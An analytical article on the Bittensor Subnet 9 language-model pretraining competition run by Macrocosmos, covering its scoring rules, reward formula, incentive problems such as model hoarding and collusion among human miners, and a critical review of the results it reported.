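# The Bittensor Subnet 9 pretraining competition run by Macrocosmos: design and results

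## What was the Subnet 9 competition, and how large did its models get?

The Subnet 9 pretraining competition was a contest on the Bittensor blockchain that paid people in cryptocurrency for training the best language model of a given size. It ran from November 2023 to June 2025, and Macrocosmos, a company that builds on Bittensor, managed it for most of that time. Competitors trained their models separately and posted the finished files on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. Other participants downloaded the files and measured how well each model predicted text drawn at random from a public dataset. The owner of the best model received almost all of the reward until a rival posted one that was better by a set margin. An early round limited models to 186 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The limit in the largest round had reached 14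 billion by the end of August 2024 and stayed at that level.

### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model and the one that takes the most computing power. The model processes an enormous amount of text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and adjusts its parameters to better predict the next token. The resulting model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so developers usually fine-tune it for conversation or another task. Even small models take a lot of computing power to pretrain. Macrocosmos, Taoverse and colleagues (2024), in *LLM pretraining*, the whitepaper with the fullest account of the competition, note that Meta used 1.46 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

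To grade a model's predictions, Subnet 9 used a standard measure called cross-entropy loss. At each step the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come next, takes its negative logarithm, and averages over the whole text:

H = −(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | xₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the text so far and yₜ is the token that follows it. Perplexity is e raised to the power H, and lower values of both are better.

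Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, and e^1.39 is about 4. This perplexity of 4 means the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model, since some writing is easier to predict, which complicates comparing scores across the different datasets the competition used.

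### Miners, validators and TAO

Bittensor consists of many subnets, each a separate market. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counted 128 in March 2026. (Maymin discloses co-owning a project on the network.) A subnet's owner sets the task and the rules, miners do the work, and validators score it. All of them earn TAO, Bittensor's token, which the network issues continuously. Maymin gives the split within a subnet as 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the owner. Until December 2025 the whole network issued one TAO every twelve seconds, or 7,200 a day. A committee vote decided how much of that each subnet received until February 2025, when a market in subnet tokens took over. The miners' pay on Subnet 9 therefore came from newly issued TAO and did not depend on anyone buying the models.

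A miner on Subnet 9 trained a model, uploaded it to Hugging Face, and recorded the files' location and hash on the blockchain. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. Validators ran software that fetched the models, tested them on random samples of text and turned the results into scores. RaoFoundation's *774M-03_09_2024* (2024), the description page of one winning model, explains that a procedure called Yuma Consensus then used every validator's scores and TAO holdings to move the scores towards a single agreed set. The miners with the highest agreed scores received the new TAO.

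A subnet has room for 256 participants, but Kassab and Bloomberg (2024), in *A Dive into Bittensor's Decentralized Training Subnets*, found only six miners on Subnet 9 in December 2024. The two analysts, whose firm Crucible Labs studied the subnets to decide how to vote as a validator, attributed the low number to the high upfront cost of training a model that might well earn nothing.

### Competition and collaborative training

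On Subnet 9, each miner produced a complete model alone. Macrocosmos and colleagues call this decentralized competition and distinguish it from decentralized training, in which a loose swarm of consumer-grade computers creates a model jointly. They take that definition of decentralized training from Pluralis Research, a company that works on the problem. Kassab and Bloomberg compare Subnet 9 to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, except that Subnet 9 pays prize money continuously.

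This distinction limited Subnet 9 models to the size that one miner could train. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 IOTA*, written after the company abandoned the design, lists as one of the design's core problems that every miner had to fit an entire model locally.

Collaboration does not automatically remove that limit. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes DiLoCo, a method in which every machine holds its own copy of the model, trains alone for up to 500 steps, and then synchronizes with the others. This pools the machines' computing power, but each machine still needs enough memory for the whole model. To get past the memory limit, the machines have to divide the model's layers among themselves. Macrocosmos and colleagues had this approach in mind when they wrote that decentralized training could in theory produce models far too big for any single miner.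 In August 2024, they considered its feasibility an open debate.

Miners built on each other's work in one indirect way. Every entry was public, so a competitor could download the leading model and continue training it, a practice the whitepaper calls rebasing. A winning model might therefore contain successive work by several teams. It still had to fit on each team's hardware, though a single "miner" could be much more than one person with a gaming PC. According to the whitepaper, entrants had moved well beyond using laptops.

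### From Const to Macrocosmos

Kassab and Bloomberg write that Macrocosmos registered Subnet 9 on 14 October 2023, and the whitepaper dates the start of the experiment to November. Other records, however, suggest that the subnet had an earlier operator. Bittensor's *Subnet 9* (2024), a documentation page last edited on 26 March 2024, still lists a code repository belonging to "unconst" as the subnet's owner. Index.vn's *Covenant AI exits Bittensor over governance concerns, TAO falls 18%* confirms that Const is the online name of Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's founder.

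Macrocosmos seems to have taken over in the spring of 2024. Macrocosmos' *Pre-Training*, an index of the company's blog posts, begins with a piece about Subnet 9 dated 13 May. Ecosyste.ms' *Pretraining*, an automated catalogue entry for the subnet's code, shows the repository under Macrocosmos' name by 29 May, as a copy of an earlier one called pretrain-subnet. The exact handover date is hard to establish because the March documentation may already have been out of date.

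The takeover looks like insiders moving a project into their own company. Macrocosmos' founders, Steffen Cruz and Will Squires, both came from the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor's core software. According to OAK Research's *Macrocosmos* (2025), Cruz had been the foundation's chief technology officer and Squires an adviser. Const still co-authored the August 2024 whitepaper, which also thanks him as a member of the Subnet 9 team, "past and present".

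### From 186 million to 14 billion parameters

Macrocosmos and colleagues list three successive caps on model size: 186 million parameters, then 700 million, then 7 billion. They capped size partly because larger models need more training text and so cost more, which could shut out skilled miners without much money. The cap was also meant to make miners win by training well rather than by adding parameters.

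The size labels were approximate. The model that led the 700M round on 9 March 2024 had about 770 million parameters, according to its RaoFoundation page, almost exactly the size of GPT-2 Large, the 2019 OpenAI model that Macrocosmos used as a point of comparison. The tenfold jump to 7B followed within weeks. Tensorplex Labs, one of the miners, has 7B entries for Subnet 9 on Hugging Face dated from 19 April 2024 onwards. Miners had been submitting 7B models for more than three weeks when Macrocosmos published a post on 13 May about scaling up parameters, which presented larger models as part of opening the training process to more people.

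Until August 2024, the subnet raised its cap on model size one step at a time. Macrocosmos then began running competitions at several sizes at once, so that newcomers could practise on a model that was cheap to train while richer teams competed on an expensive one. Competitions at 700M, 3B and 7B went live together on 12 August according to the whitepaper, or 13 August according to Macrocosmos' *September 12, 2024 Report*, a slide deck on all of the company's subnets. An experimental second 7B competition with a lower threshold for displacing the leader ran alongside them, but Macrocosmos had removed it by the time of the report.

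The whitepaper gives two planned launch dates for the 14B competition, 10 September 2024 in a footnote and before the end of August in the roadmap. According to the September report, the competition opened on 27 August, two weeks ahead of schedule, with 42% of the subnet's reward pool. Five miners had entered by 12 September.

Validators had trouble keeping up with models of this size. A 14B model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 28 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text. From 2 September, Macrocosmos' guide *Validator* required validators to use an Nvidia A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, although 40 would have been enough. In October, a software release set the time limit for scoring too low, so some 14B entries received an infinite loss and Macrocosmos had to make the validators test them again.

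The largest models had 14 billion parameters, about 75 times the first cap. That was large for a handful of independent teams but small next to what the big companies were training at the time. The biggest Llama 3.1 model, for example, has 405 billion parameters. Macrocosmos and colleagues planned to use results from the smaller contests to design "much larger competitions". Instead, money shifted towards the 14B size, and the text that the models had to predict changed several times.

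### The text behind the scores

At first, validators drew their test passages from Falcon RefinedWeb, a large public collection of filtered web pages. They took a new sample each time because miners could read the validators' code and would have memorized a fixed test. Miners trained on the same dataset, so the choice of dataset affected the models themselves as well as their scores. Macrocosmos concluded that Falcon's lower-quality text was limiting the miners' progress. On 29 May 2024 it published a post explaining why it was updating the datasets, and the validators moved to FineWeb, a newer web collection of 15 trillion tokens, and then to FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational value.

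The loss curve for the 7B competition drops suddenly at the switch to FineWeb-Edu, and Macrocosmos and colleagues attribute this to the improved dataset. At least part of the drop would have happened without any improvement in the models, because FineWeb-Edu is easier to predict than Falcon RefinedWeb. In the whitepaper's table, Mistral-7B, an outside model that Macrocosmos used for comparison, has a perplexity of 9.1 on Falcon RefinedWeb and 7.2 on FineWeb-Edu.

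Scoring on one dataset had another drawback, which the whitepaper acknowledges: miners had no reason to train on anything else. A model that never has to predict computer code, for example, has little cause to learn it. Macrocosmos planned to bring in several datasets by 17 September 2024, but the first mixture arrived in November, and only in a second 14B contest that ran beside the existing one. The release notes for the subnet's software, Macrocosmos' *Releases*, contain the details:

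| Release | Competitions and share of reward | Text used for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | 3B (29%), 14B (57%), mixed-data 14B (14%) | FineWeb-Edu; in the mixed contest, 95% FineWeb-Edu and 5% code |
| 3 December 2024 | 3B (20%), 14B (40%), mixed-data 14B (40%) | FineWeb-Edu; in the mixed contest, 85% FineWeb-Edu and 15% code |
| 16 January 2025 | 3B (30%), 14B (70%) | For both sizes: 35% code, 30% FineWeb, 25% FineWeb-Edu, 5% scientific papers, 5% mathematics |

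The November release also retired the 700M competition, and by then the 7B competition no longer received a share of the rewards. Within about ten weeks of the first mixture, code had gone from nothing to the largest component of the mixture in the main competition. The 14B models' share of the rewards rose from 42% at their launch to 80% in December, counting both competitions, then settled at 70%.

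On 17 March 2025 Macrocosmos added the subnet's first multimodal competition, meaning one that went beyond text. Fixes in the later release notes show that it involved text-to-speech models. The 3B and 14B contests continued alongside it, but only briefly. On 17 June 2025 Macrocosmos announced that Subnet 9 had a new system, IOTA, in which miners train parts of one shared model. In *An Interview with Will Squires from Macrocosmos*, Squires later told Kassab that the change was made because the old design had fully matured and still could not compete with the centralized labs, partly due to how expensive it was to take part.

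## How were models scored and paid, and what did the rules encourage?

After uploading a model, a miner recorded it on the blockchain. This record tied the model to that miner and to a date, since every blockchain entry belongs to a numbered block. The date mattered because the scoring rules favoured older models. According to Macrocosmos and colleagues, miners could upload only their model's weights (its learned parameters) and no code of their own, which limited the harm a malicious entry could do to people who downloaded it.

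### Testing a model

According to Macrocosmos' documentation for Subnet 9, each competition had its own list of permitted model types, sequence lengths and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). The tokenizer rule helped keep the contest fair. Perplexity is an average per token, so a model whose tokenizer cuts words into many small, easily guessed pieces can score better without predicting the text as a whole any better.

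Miners knew in advance which dataset the test would use, but validators drew passages from it at random when they ran the test, so miners could not simply memorize them. Macrocosmos and colleagues decided against standard benchmarks such as HellaSwag and MMLU-Pro for a similar reason. They cite Goodhart's Law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it, and they expected miners to optimize very hard for anything that paid. They argue that with a dataset as big as FineWeb-Edu, the only practical way to do well on a random sample is to do well on the whole dataset.

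Before scoring a model, the validator had it generate a fixed number of tokens from prompts in the first two batches of the sample, then checked whether the outputs were repetitive or too similar to each other. A model that failed received an infinite loss on every batch. The check was probably more useful against entries that used some trick to get a low loss without being able to write than against models no better than random guessing, which is how the whitepaper describes those that failed. Models that bad would have had a very high loss anyway.

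The validator then calculated the perplexity of each remaining model on each batch. Because the passages were sampled randomly, two validators could test the same models on different passages and disagree about a close result. Macrocosmos planned to enlarge the samples by 24 September 2024 to reduce this variance, according to its *September 12, 2024 Report*.

### Pairwise wins and the epsilon threshold

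Validators compared the models in pairs, one batch at a time, rather than ranking them by average perplexity. An early version of the *Subnet 9 Leaderboard* on Hugging Face described the winners as the models with the best "head-to-head loss".

Suppose that model i is older than model j, and that their perplexities on batch k are Lᵢₖ and Lⱼₖ. The newer model wins the batch only if

Lⱼₖ < (1 − ε) Lᵢₖ

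Otherwise the older model wins. The constant ε, called the epsilon threshold, was 0.5% when Macrocosmos and colleagues wrote in August 2024. The best 7B model at the time had a perplexity of 8.593 on FineWeb-Edu, so a challenger needed to get below 8.593 × 0.995, or about 8.550. With a threshold of 0.1%, the cutoff would have been about 8.584.

The threshold was there because every model was public, and a miner could otherwise have downloaded the leading model, changed it very slightly, and taken the reward with a tiny or even accidental improvement. The threshold made an exact copy lose to the original on every batch.

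The rule applied to each batch separately, so 8.550 was not a sharp cutoff for the average. A challenger with that average would win some batches and lose others, and its payment depended on how many it won.

Whether the 0.5% applied to perplexity or cross-entropy is unclear. The whitepaper applies the threshold to perplexity, and the subnet's documentation also names perplexity as the measure of quality. The validators' software may have used cross-entropy instead. Macrocosmos ran a sister contest for fine-tuned models on Subnet 37, and *Subnet 37 Competitions* describes a test there that computes cross-entropy loss on a sample of FineWeb. The two measures always rank two models the same way on a given batch, but a 0.5% reduction in one is not a 0.5% reduction in the other. A perplexity of 8.593 is a cross-entropy of about 2.151. Reducing that by 0.5% gives 2.140, which is a perplexity of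 about 8.50. If the software used cross-entropy, challengers at this level had to reduce perplexity by about 1.1%, more than twice what the whitepaper implies.

### Turning wins into pay

With n models and m batches, each model took part in (n − 1) × m comparisons. Its win rate R was the number it won, W, divided by that total:

Rᵢ = Wᵢ / ((n − 1) m)

The validator converted the win rates into weights, or shares of the reward, with a function called softmax:

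wᵢ = e^(Rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(Rⱼ/T)

The sum runs over all the models. (The whitepaper has it running over the batches, which must be a slip.) T is the temperature, and setting it low exaggerates small differences. Subnet 9 used 0.01, which Macrocosmos and colleagues say gives 96% of the weight to the best model.

That 96% can't be a constant, because the formula depends on how far ahead the leader is. Take two models tested on 100 batches, where one wins 52 and the other 48. Their win rates differ by 0.04, so the leader's weight is e⁴, or about 55, times the other's. The leader gets 98%. A narrower lead, or a larger number of close rivals, gives a different answer:

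| Leader's advantage in win rate | Leader's share against one rival | Leader's share against five equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73% | 35% |
| 0.02 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.04 | 98% | 92% |
| 0.10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of models being compared also affects the leader's share. If six models are in a strict order, with each beating every model below it on every batch, neighbours in the ranking are 0.2 apart in win rate and the leader's share is nearly 100%. With 101 models in the same strict order, neighbours are 0.01 apart and the leader's share drops to about 63%. So the formula was close to winner-takes-all only when validators compared fairly few models at once. That seems to have been the normal situation on Subnet 9, which had six miners when Kassab and Bloomberg looked at it.

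Each validator blended its new weights with its earlier ones in a moving average, so a new leader's share rose over several rounds and one lucky sample made little difference. The validator also used the weights and win rates to decide which models to test first in the next round. It periodically submitted its weights to the blockchain, where Yuma Consensus combined them with those of the other validators and the network paid out TAO. Macrocosmos and colleagues estimate that miners had earned about $5 million in total by August 2024.

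### The case for paying only the leader

On Subnet 1, where miners answered requests from users, Macrocosmos instead rewarded several miners, since the second-best was useful whenever the best was busy. Macrocosmos and colleagues argue that pretraining is different because people mostly want the leading model. They wanted a small group of committed miners competing intensely, and they credit the reward structure with making the miners more professional.

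Once Subnet 9 had several competitions, the top 3B model and the top 14B model each earned their competition's share of the TAO. The second-place model in each competition still earned almost nothing.

This was a reasonable way to get a good model out of a few strong teams, but it wasted much of what the other teams did. Macrocosmos' *Why IOTA is different*, which promotes the replacement system, says the old design discarded all the work outside the best model, even when some of it was new and useful. The losing files stayed public, but a miner who continued from the leader's model got none of the training that had gone into the others. Teams also had little reason to explain their methods to each other. Kassab and Bloomberg observed that valuable insights on Subnet 9 often stayed with the winning miners, and TAO Daily's *What's left when the winner takes all?* says such subnets lose collaboration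 in exchange for attracting the best talent.

### Model hoarding

The rules also gave the leader a reason to withhold its best models. Suppose team A leads with a published model at 8.593 and has two better unpublished ones, at 8.45 and 8.30. A already receives nearly all the reward, so publishing the 8.45 model would earn it nothing more and would give its rivals a better model to start from. A's best move is to wait. If team B takes the lead with a model at 8.54, A can publish the 8.45 model and go back to waiting.

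A could even lose its lead by publishing an improvement too early, because a replacement model got a new date. If a rival posted a copy of A's 8.593 model, the copy would earn nothing as long as the original was there. But if A then replaced the original with a model at 8.567, the copy would become the older entry. A's new model would be only 0.3% better, which is less than the threshold, so it would tend to lose to the copy.

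In their discussion of the threshold, Macrocosmos and colleagues say a miner's ideal strategy is to publish one leading model and hold several stronger ones in reserve. They write that the subnet's loss will fall steeply as long as two miners do this. A page later, they call the same behaviour a design flaw and a misalignment between the miner's interests and the subnet's. These descriptions can both be right. Two teams with reserves and similar abilities will keep forcing each other to publish. Hoarding did the most damage when one team was far ahead, because that team could stop publishing altogether, and the public leaderboard would then stop improving while the best model stayed private.

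A fixed threshold also discouraged challengers from publishing smaller improvements. A challenger whose model scored 8.56 had beaten the leader, but not by enough to earn a meaningful share, so it had little reason to publish.

### Lower and decaying thresholds

Macrocosmos first responded with an experiment. On 8 August 2024, according to the whitepaper, it introduced a second 7B competition, called 7B*, with the same rules as the first except for a threshold of 0.1%. It planned to compare the two directly and find the best threshold. The trial lasted five weeks at most, as the *September 12, 2024 Report* lists 7B* as removed. That report gives no result, and five weeks is a short time for such a comparison when each team may need weeks to train a model.

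By then the company had switched to a threshold that shrank over time. The same report lists this "decaying epsilon" as active, along with changes meant to get miners to submit their "absolute best models". Macrocosmos introduced a similar rule on Subnet 37.

The January 2025 release notes for the subnet's software list two schedules for lowering the threshold in each competition and label both as updated. For the 14B models, the threshold falls from 0.5% to 0.02% over five days in one schedule and to 0.05% over ten days in the other. For the 3B models, it falls to 0.02% over four days or to 0.05% over seven. One schedule in each pair is presumably the old one. Under either, a new leader's protection started at 0.5% and fell to a tenth of that or less within ten days.

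This encouraged a leader who was holding back a better model to publish it before being overtaken. To overtake a leader at 8.593, a challenger would have to get below about 8.589 at a threshold of 0.05%, but only below about 8.591 at 0.02%. Publishing the better model would also give the leader a new period of protection, assuming the decay ran from each model's upload.

When the threshold had decayed to its low end, some of the problem it was meant to solve returned. A rival could download an ageing leading model, train it a little further, and collect nearly the whole reward for an improvement no user would notice. The decaying threshold was a compromise between protecting the leader for too long and paying for trivial changes, and it did some of both.

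The decaying threshold also left the main cause of hoarding in place. Even with no threshold, a leader nobody can beat gains nothing by publishing a better model. Macrocosmos' researchers seem to have come to the same view. Months after that change, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, still named hoarding as a core issue of the old design and blamed it on the winner-takes-all rewards.

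### Rebasing and obstructed weights

Rebasing, the practice of continuing from a rival's published model, was meant to stop any team from building an unbeatable lead. It also made entry cheaper, since newcomers could skip most of the pretraining. Macrocosmos and colleagues admit that rebasing could not stop hoarding by itself, because the leader's advantage is in what it has not published, which rivals cannot build on.

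Rebasing also hurt whoever had paid for the original training. One team might spend months bringing a model to the top, only for another to download it, improve it by half a percent and take nearly all the income, because the rules rewarded only the latest improvement. This gave some miners a motive to publish a model that scored well but was useless as a starting point.

The whitepaper describes two known ways of doing this, both of which change the size of certain weights while leaving the model's predictions almost as good as before. In the first, a miner shrinks weights that come just before a normalization layer, which rescales its input and so hides the change. According to Macrocosmos and colleagues, further training then adjusts those weights by too little to have any effect. In the second, a miner greatly enlarges some rarely used weights in the final layers. The model runs almost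 normally until somebody resumes training, when huge adjustments spread through the network and wreck it.

A perplexity test would not detect either trick, because validators only ran the models and did not try to train them. Macrocosmos and colleagues relied on monitoring and red-teaming (deliberately trying to break their own system). By September 2024, Macrocosmos had gone further on Subnet 37 and prohibited models that others could not train. Miners' tactics on Subnet 9 still concerned Macrocosmos enough that it published a post about them, "Monsters, vampires, and X-rays", on 31 October 2024.

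### Collusion

Macrocosmos and colleagues also claim that winner-takes-all discourages miners from forming cabals. They reason that only one model can win, so nobody gains by running many miners at once. A leader who receives the whole reward has no use for partners, and a second team can earn only by beating the leader.

Subnet 9's rules gave people little reason to run many miners with the same model. On a subnet that pays the top ten, one person could enter the same model ten times and fill all the places. On Subnet 9, the other nine entries would have earned almost nothing.

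The claim about partners is much weaker, because it treats the leader's position as secure. A leader who expects a rival to overtake it next week could gain a lot from an agreement. Suppose two teams are well ahead of everyone else and would otherwise take turns at the top, each earning about half of the reward over time. If they agree to leave the current model in place and split the income, each still earns about half and saves the cost of training. The whitepaper predicts that competition between two hoarders will drive the loss down, but under this agreement the loss would stop falling. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because they can't tell whether a team is withholding a better model or doesn't have one.

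Because several competitions ran at once, two teams could also agree to split the prizes, with one taking the 3B prize and the other the 14B prize. Such deals are easiest to keep when there are few participants, and Macrocosmos and colleagues wanted a small community of miners. A newcomer could still break up a cartel by downloading the leading model and improving it, and the decaying threshold made that easier. But the newcomer would need the hardware and skill to train a model of that size, and the cartel could respond with whatever it had in reserve.

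The whitepaper's argument also leaves out the validators. A miner could run a validator, and tipping a close result is worth far more when nearly all the money goes to one model than when it is split more evenly. The protection against this came from Yuma Consensus and the other validators' scores, not from winner-takes-all.

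## What results did Macrocosmos report, and do they support its claims?

Macrocosmos and colleagues published the main results in an August 2024 whitepaper, which compared the subnet's best 700M and 7B models with well-known outside models. They concluded that the subnet's models matched or beat others of their size. Their figures support this for the 700M model, which clearly beat GPT-2 Large, but only partly for the 7B model. No published figures support a later claim about 14B models.

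Both tables in the whitepaper give perplexities on three datasets. Wikitext103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles. The other two are web collections that validators used for scoring, first Falcon RefinedWeb and then FineWeb-Edu.

### The 700M model

| Model | Parameters | Wikitext103 | Falcon RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 30.13 | 35.25 | 29.63 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 19.50 | 23.89 | 19.5 |
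| Subnet 9's best | 769M | 15.89 | 15.57 | 15.21 |
| Phi-2 | 2.8B | 9.79 | 15.19 | 12.09 |

The subnet's model outperformed GPT-2 Large on all three datasets, with perplexity 19% lower on Wikitext103, 22% lower on FineWeb-Edu and 35% lower on Falcon RefinedWeb, which validators were using at the time.

Macrocosmos and colleagues also call it remarkable that the model came close to Phi-2, a Microsoft model almost four times the size, but it came close only on Falcon RefinedWeb. Its perplexity was 26% higher than Phi-2's on FineWeb-Edu and 62% higher on Wikitext103. They do not mention these gaps when they conclude that the 700M models were comparable to much larger ones.

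### The 7B model

| Model | Parameters | Wikitext103 | Falcon RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 6.9B | 6.563 | 11.063 | 9.938 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2B | 4.93 | 9.113 | 7.178 |
| Subnet 9's best | 6.9B | 7.084 | 13.648 | 8.593 |

Here the subnet's model beat Falcon-7B only on FineWeb-Edu, the new scoring dataset, where its perplexity was 14% lower. Its perplexity was 8% higher on Wikitext103 and 23% higher on Falcon RefinedWeb. Macrocosmos and colleagues correctly claim a win on FineWeb-Edu alone when they discuss the table, but they write in their conclusion that the 7B models matched Falcon-7B "across every benchmark test that was used", which contradicts the table. The 23% gap is too large to call a match, since it is more than 40 times the margin by which one miner's model had to beat another's, though a generous reader might call the 8% gap one.

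Mistral-7B had the best results on all three datasets. Macrocosmos and colleagues describe the subnet model's results on Wikitext103 and Falcon RefinedWeb as approaching the state of the art, but the model trailed Mistral most on those two datasets, by 44% and 50%.

### The advantage of a familiar dataset

Both subnet models did best, relative to their rivals, on the text that miners were being paid to predict. One way to measure this is to take each model in the two tables and calculate how much its perplexity changes between Falcon RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu:

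| Model | Change from Falcon RefinedWeb to FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −16% |
| GPT-2 Large | −18% |
| Phi-2 | −20% |
| Mistral-7B | −21% |
| Falcon-7B | −10% |
| Subnet 9's best 700M model | −2% |
| Subnet 9's best 7B model | −37% |

The first four models, which have no special connection to Falcon RefinedWeb, all did better on FineWeb-Edu than on Falcon RefinedWeb, by similar amounts. The subnet's 700M model, from when validators scored on Falcon RefinedWeb, did barely better on FineWeb-Edu, while the 7B model, which led after the switch to FineWeb-Edu, did far better on it. This pattern would be expected if each subnet model had specialised in the dataset used to score it.

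Falcon-7B also had an advantage on RefinedWeb, because its developers created that dataset and used it as the model's main training data. The subnet model's heavy loss to Falcon on RefinedWeb therefore understates its quality, and its win on FineWeb-Edu overstates it. Wikitext103 is the most neutral of the three datasets, and Falcon won there by a modest margin.

The table also shows roughly how much switching datasets contributed to the sudden fall in the 7B loss curve. The best 7B model scored 8.593 on FineWeb-Edu but would have appeared at 13.648 if validators had still been using Falcon RefinedWeb, so the drop is a poor measure of how much the models improved.

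### Different tokenizers

The subnet's tokenizer rule applied only to miners, so it did not address tokenizer differences in comparisons with outside models. Models with large vocabularies are at a disadvantage in those comparisons because they split a passage into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict.

Macrocosmos and colleagues don't name the tokenizers behind their tables or mention correcting for differences between them. According to a note on the early *Subnet 9 Leaderboard*, its benchmark perplexities used a stride of 512, so the test moved through the text 512 tokens at a time. The stride affects how much context a model gets, but it doesn't correct for differences between tokenizers.

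The whitepaper's 7B model probably had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The best evidence is Tensorplex Labs' description page for *Sumo-T9-7B-v0.1*, another leading entry from the competition's 7B round, which had a vocabulary of that size and was compatible with GPT-4's tokenizer. Falcon-7B's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens and Mistral-7B's has 32,000, so the whitepaper's comparison was probably unfair to the subnet's own model.

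How unfair depends on the number of tokens. A model's total loss on a passage is the number of tokens, N, times the logarithm of its perplexity, so two models predict the passage equally well when

N₁ × ln(perplexity₁) = N₂ × ln(perplexity₂)

On FineWeb-Edu the logarithms are 2.151 for the subnet's model and 1.971 for Mistral's. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.916, so the two would be level if the subnet's tokenizer needed 8.4% fewer tokens than Mistral's for the same text. The same calculation for the other datasets gives:

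| Dataset | Fewer tokens needed to equal Falcon-7B | Fewer tokens needed to equal Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext103 | 3.9% | 18.5% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 8.0% | 15.5% |
| FineWeb-Edu | already ahead | 8.4% |

A vocabulary three times the size of Mistral's could plausibly encode the same text in 8% fewer tokens. The subnet's model may therefore have been about as good as Mistral at predicting FineWeb-Edu, and about as good as Falcon on Wikitext103. The larger gaps in the table are harder to explain this way. The 700M model's win over GPT-2 Large seems sound, because its tokenizer would have had to split the text into at least 7% more tokens than GPT-2's to cancel even the narrowest lead.

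Macrocosmos could have avoided the problem by dividing each model's total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every model. A contest in training very small language models uses this measure, called bits per byte, for that reason, according to its rules hosted on Mintlify.

### Old rivals and a narrow test

When the whitepaper came out in August 2024, GPT-2 Large was five years old and Falcon-7B was more than a year old. The abstract calls both "industry-leading", but neither was by then. Macrocosmos and colleagues knew of stronger models. For example, they cite the computing time Meta spent on Llama 3.1 8B but leave that model out of their table.

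Macrocosmos chose modest comparisons because it thinks the subnet should be compared with projects of similar size. The biggest companies spend billions of dollars and employ thousands of researchers and developers, while the subnet relied on a small group. That is reasonable for judging whether the teams did well with what they had, but someone choosing a 7B model to build on in August 2024 would have wanted a comparison with Llama 3.1.

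Perplexity is a reasonable measure for comparing pretrained models, and developers still use it. For instance, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the company's models with open ones partly on perplexity. But perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with arithmetic or specialist knowledge, so a model can predict ordinary web pages well and still be poor at both.

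Macrocosmos and colleagues accept that any machine-learning expert would see letting miners know the test dataset as a red flag for overfitting. They respond that the models also did well on common benchmarks that miners weren't training on. This is decent evidence against the crudest kind of overfitting, where a model memorises passages and learns little else. It doesn't rule out that the models specialised in one kind of text, which the whitepaper's 7B results suggest they did.

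A better test would have compared the models' loss on their training data with their loss on similar text outside it. The scoring system couldn't make this comparison, because validators drew their samples from the same public dataset that miners were free to train on.

### Sumo-T9-7B

For standard benchmarks, the most detailed results come from a miner. Tensorplex Labs, a Singapore startup, released Sumo-T9-7B in May 2024, about a month after the 7B competition began, and tested it on six common benchmarks. These are its scores, in per cent, next to three of the four models that the company used for comparison:

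| Benchmark | Sumo-T9-7B | Falcon-7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 47.5 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 53.3 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 10.3 | 4.3 | 12.1 | 49.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 76.7 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 79.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 44.3 | 25.8 | 41.2 | 62.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 37.2 | 34.3 | 39.0 | 43.9 |
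| Winogrande (working out what a word refers to) | 70.2 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 73.0 |
| Average | 47.7 | 41.9 | 47.3 | 60.1 |

Sumo beat Falcon-7B on all six benchmarks, which supports the subnet's claim over Falcon better than anything in the whitepaper. Benchmark scores also largely avoid the tokenizer problem, since they count correct answers. Tensorplex Labs says Sumo outperformed Llama 2 as well, but it led by only 0.4 points on average and lost on two of the six benchmarks, which is closer to a tie. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released the day before the 7B competition began, was 12 points ahead of Sumo.

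More than half of Sumo's total lead over Falcon came from MMLU. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and Falcon did barely better than that. Sumo's 44.3% is surprising because Tensorplex Labs lists Falcon RefinedWeb as the model's only training data, and that was also Falcon's main source. The company doesn't give the number of training tokens or say whether it started from scratch or from an existing model, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from training done for Subnet 9.

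### The evidence for 3B and 14B models

In the 2025 paper on IOTA, the system that replaced the competition, Quinque and colleagues write that Subnet 9 had shown in August 2024 that miners could train models of 700 million to 14 billion parameters that surpassed established baselines. They cite the whitepaper, which contains no 14B results. It describes the 14B competition as a future plan and leaves the results of the newer competitions, including the 3B one, to later work. The 14B competition opened on 27 August, so miners would have had less than a week to produce a convincing result that month.

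Quinque and colleagues name GPT-2 Large and Falcon-7B as the baselines. A 14B model has twice as many parameters as Falcon-7B and about 18 times as many as GPT-2 Large, so even if it did beat them, that would not show that the subnet could match other developers at the same size. Macrocosmos nevertheless repeats the claim in its documentation for IOTA.

Some results for the larger models probably existed. Macrocosmos and colleagues referred readers to a live dashboard, and the *September 12, 2024 Report* lists a first comparison of top miners' models with state-of-the-art models on standard benchmarks among that August's milestones, but its slides contain no scores. By May 2025, the Hugging Face page for Macrocosmos' *pretraining-leaderboard* was showing a runtime error.

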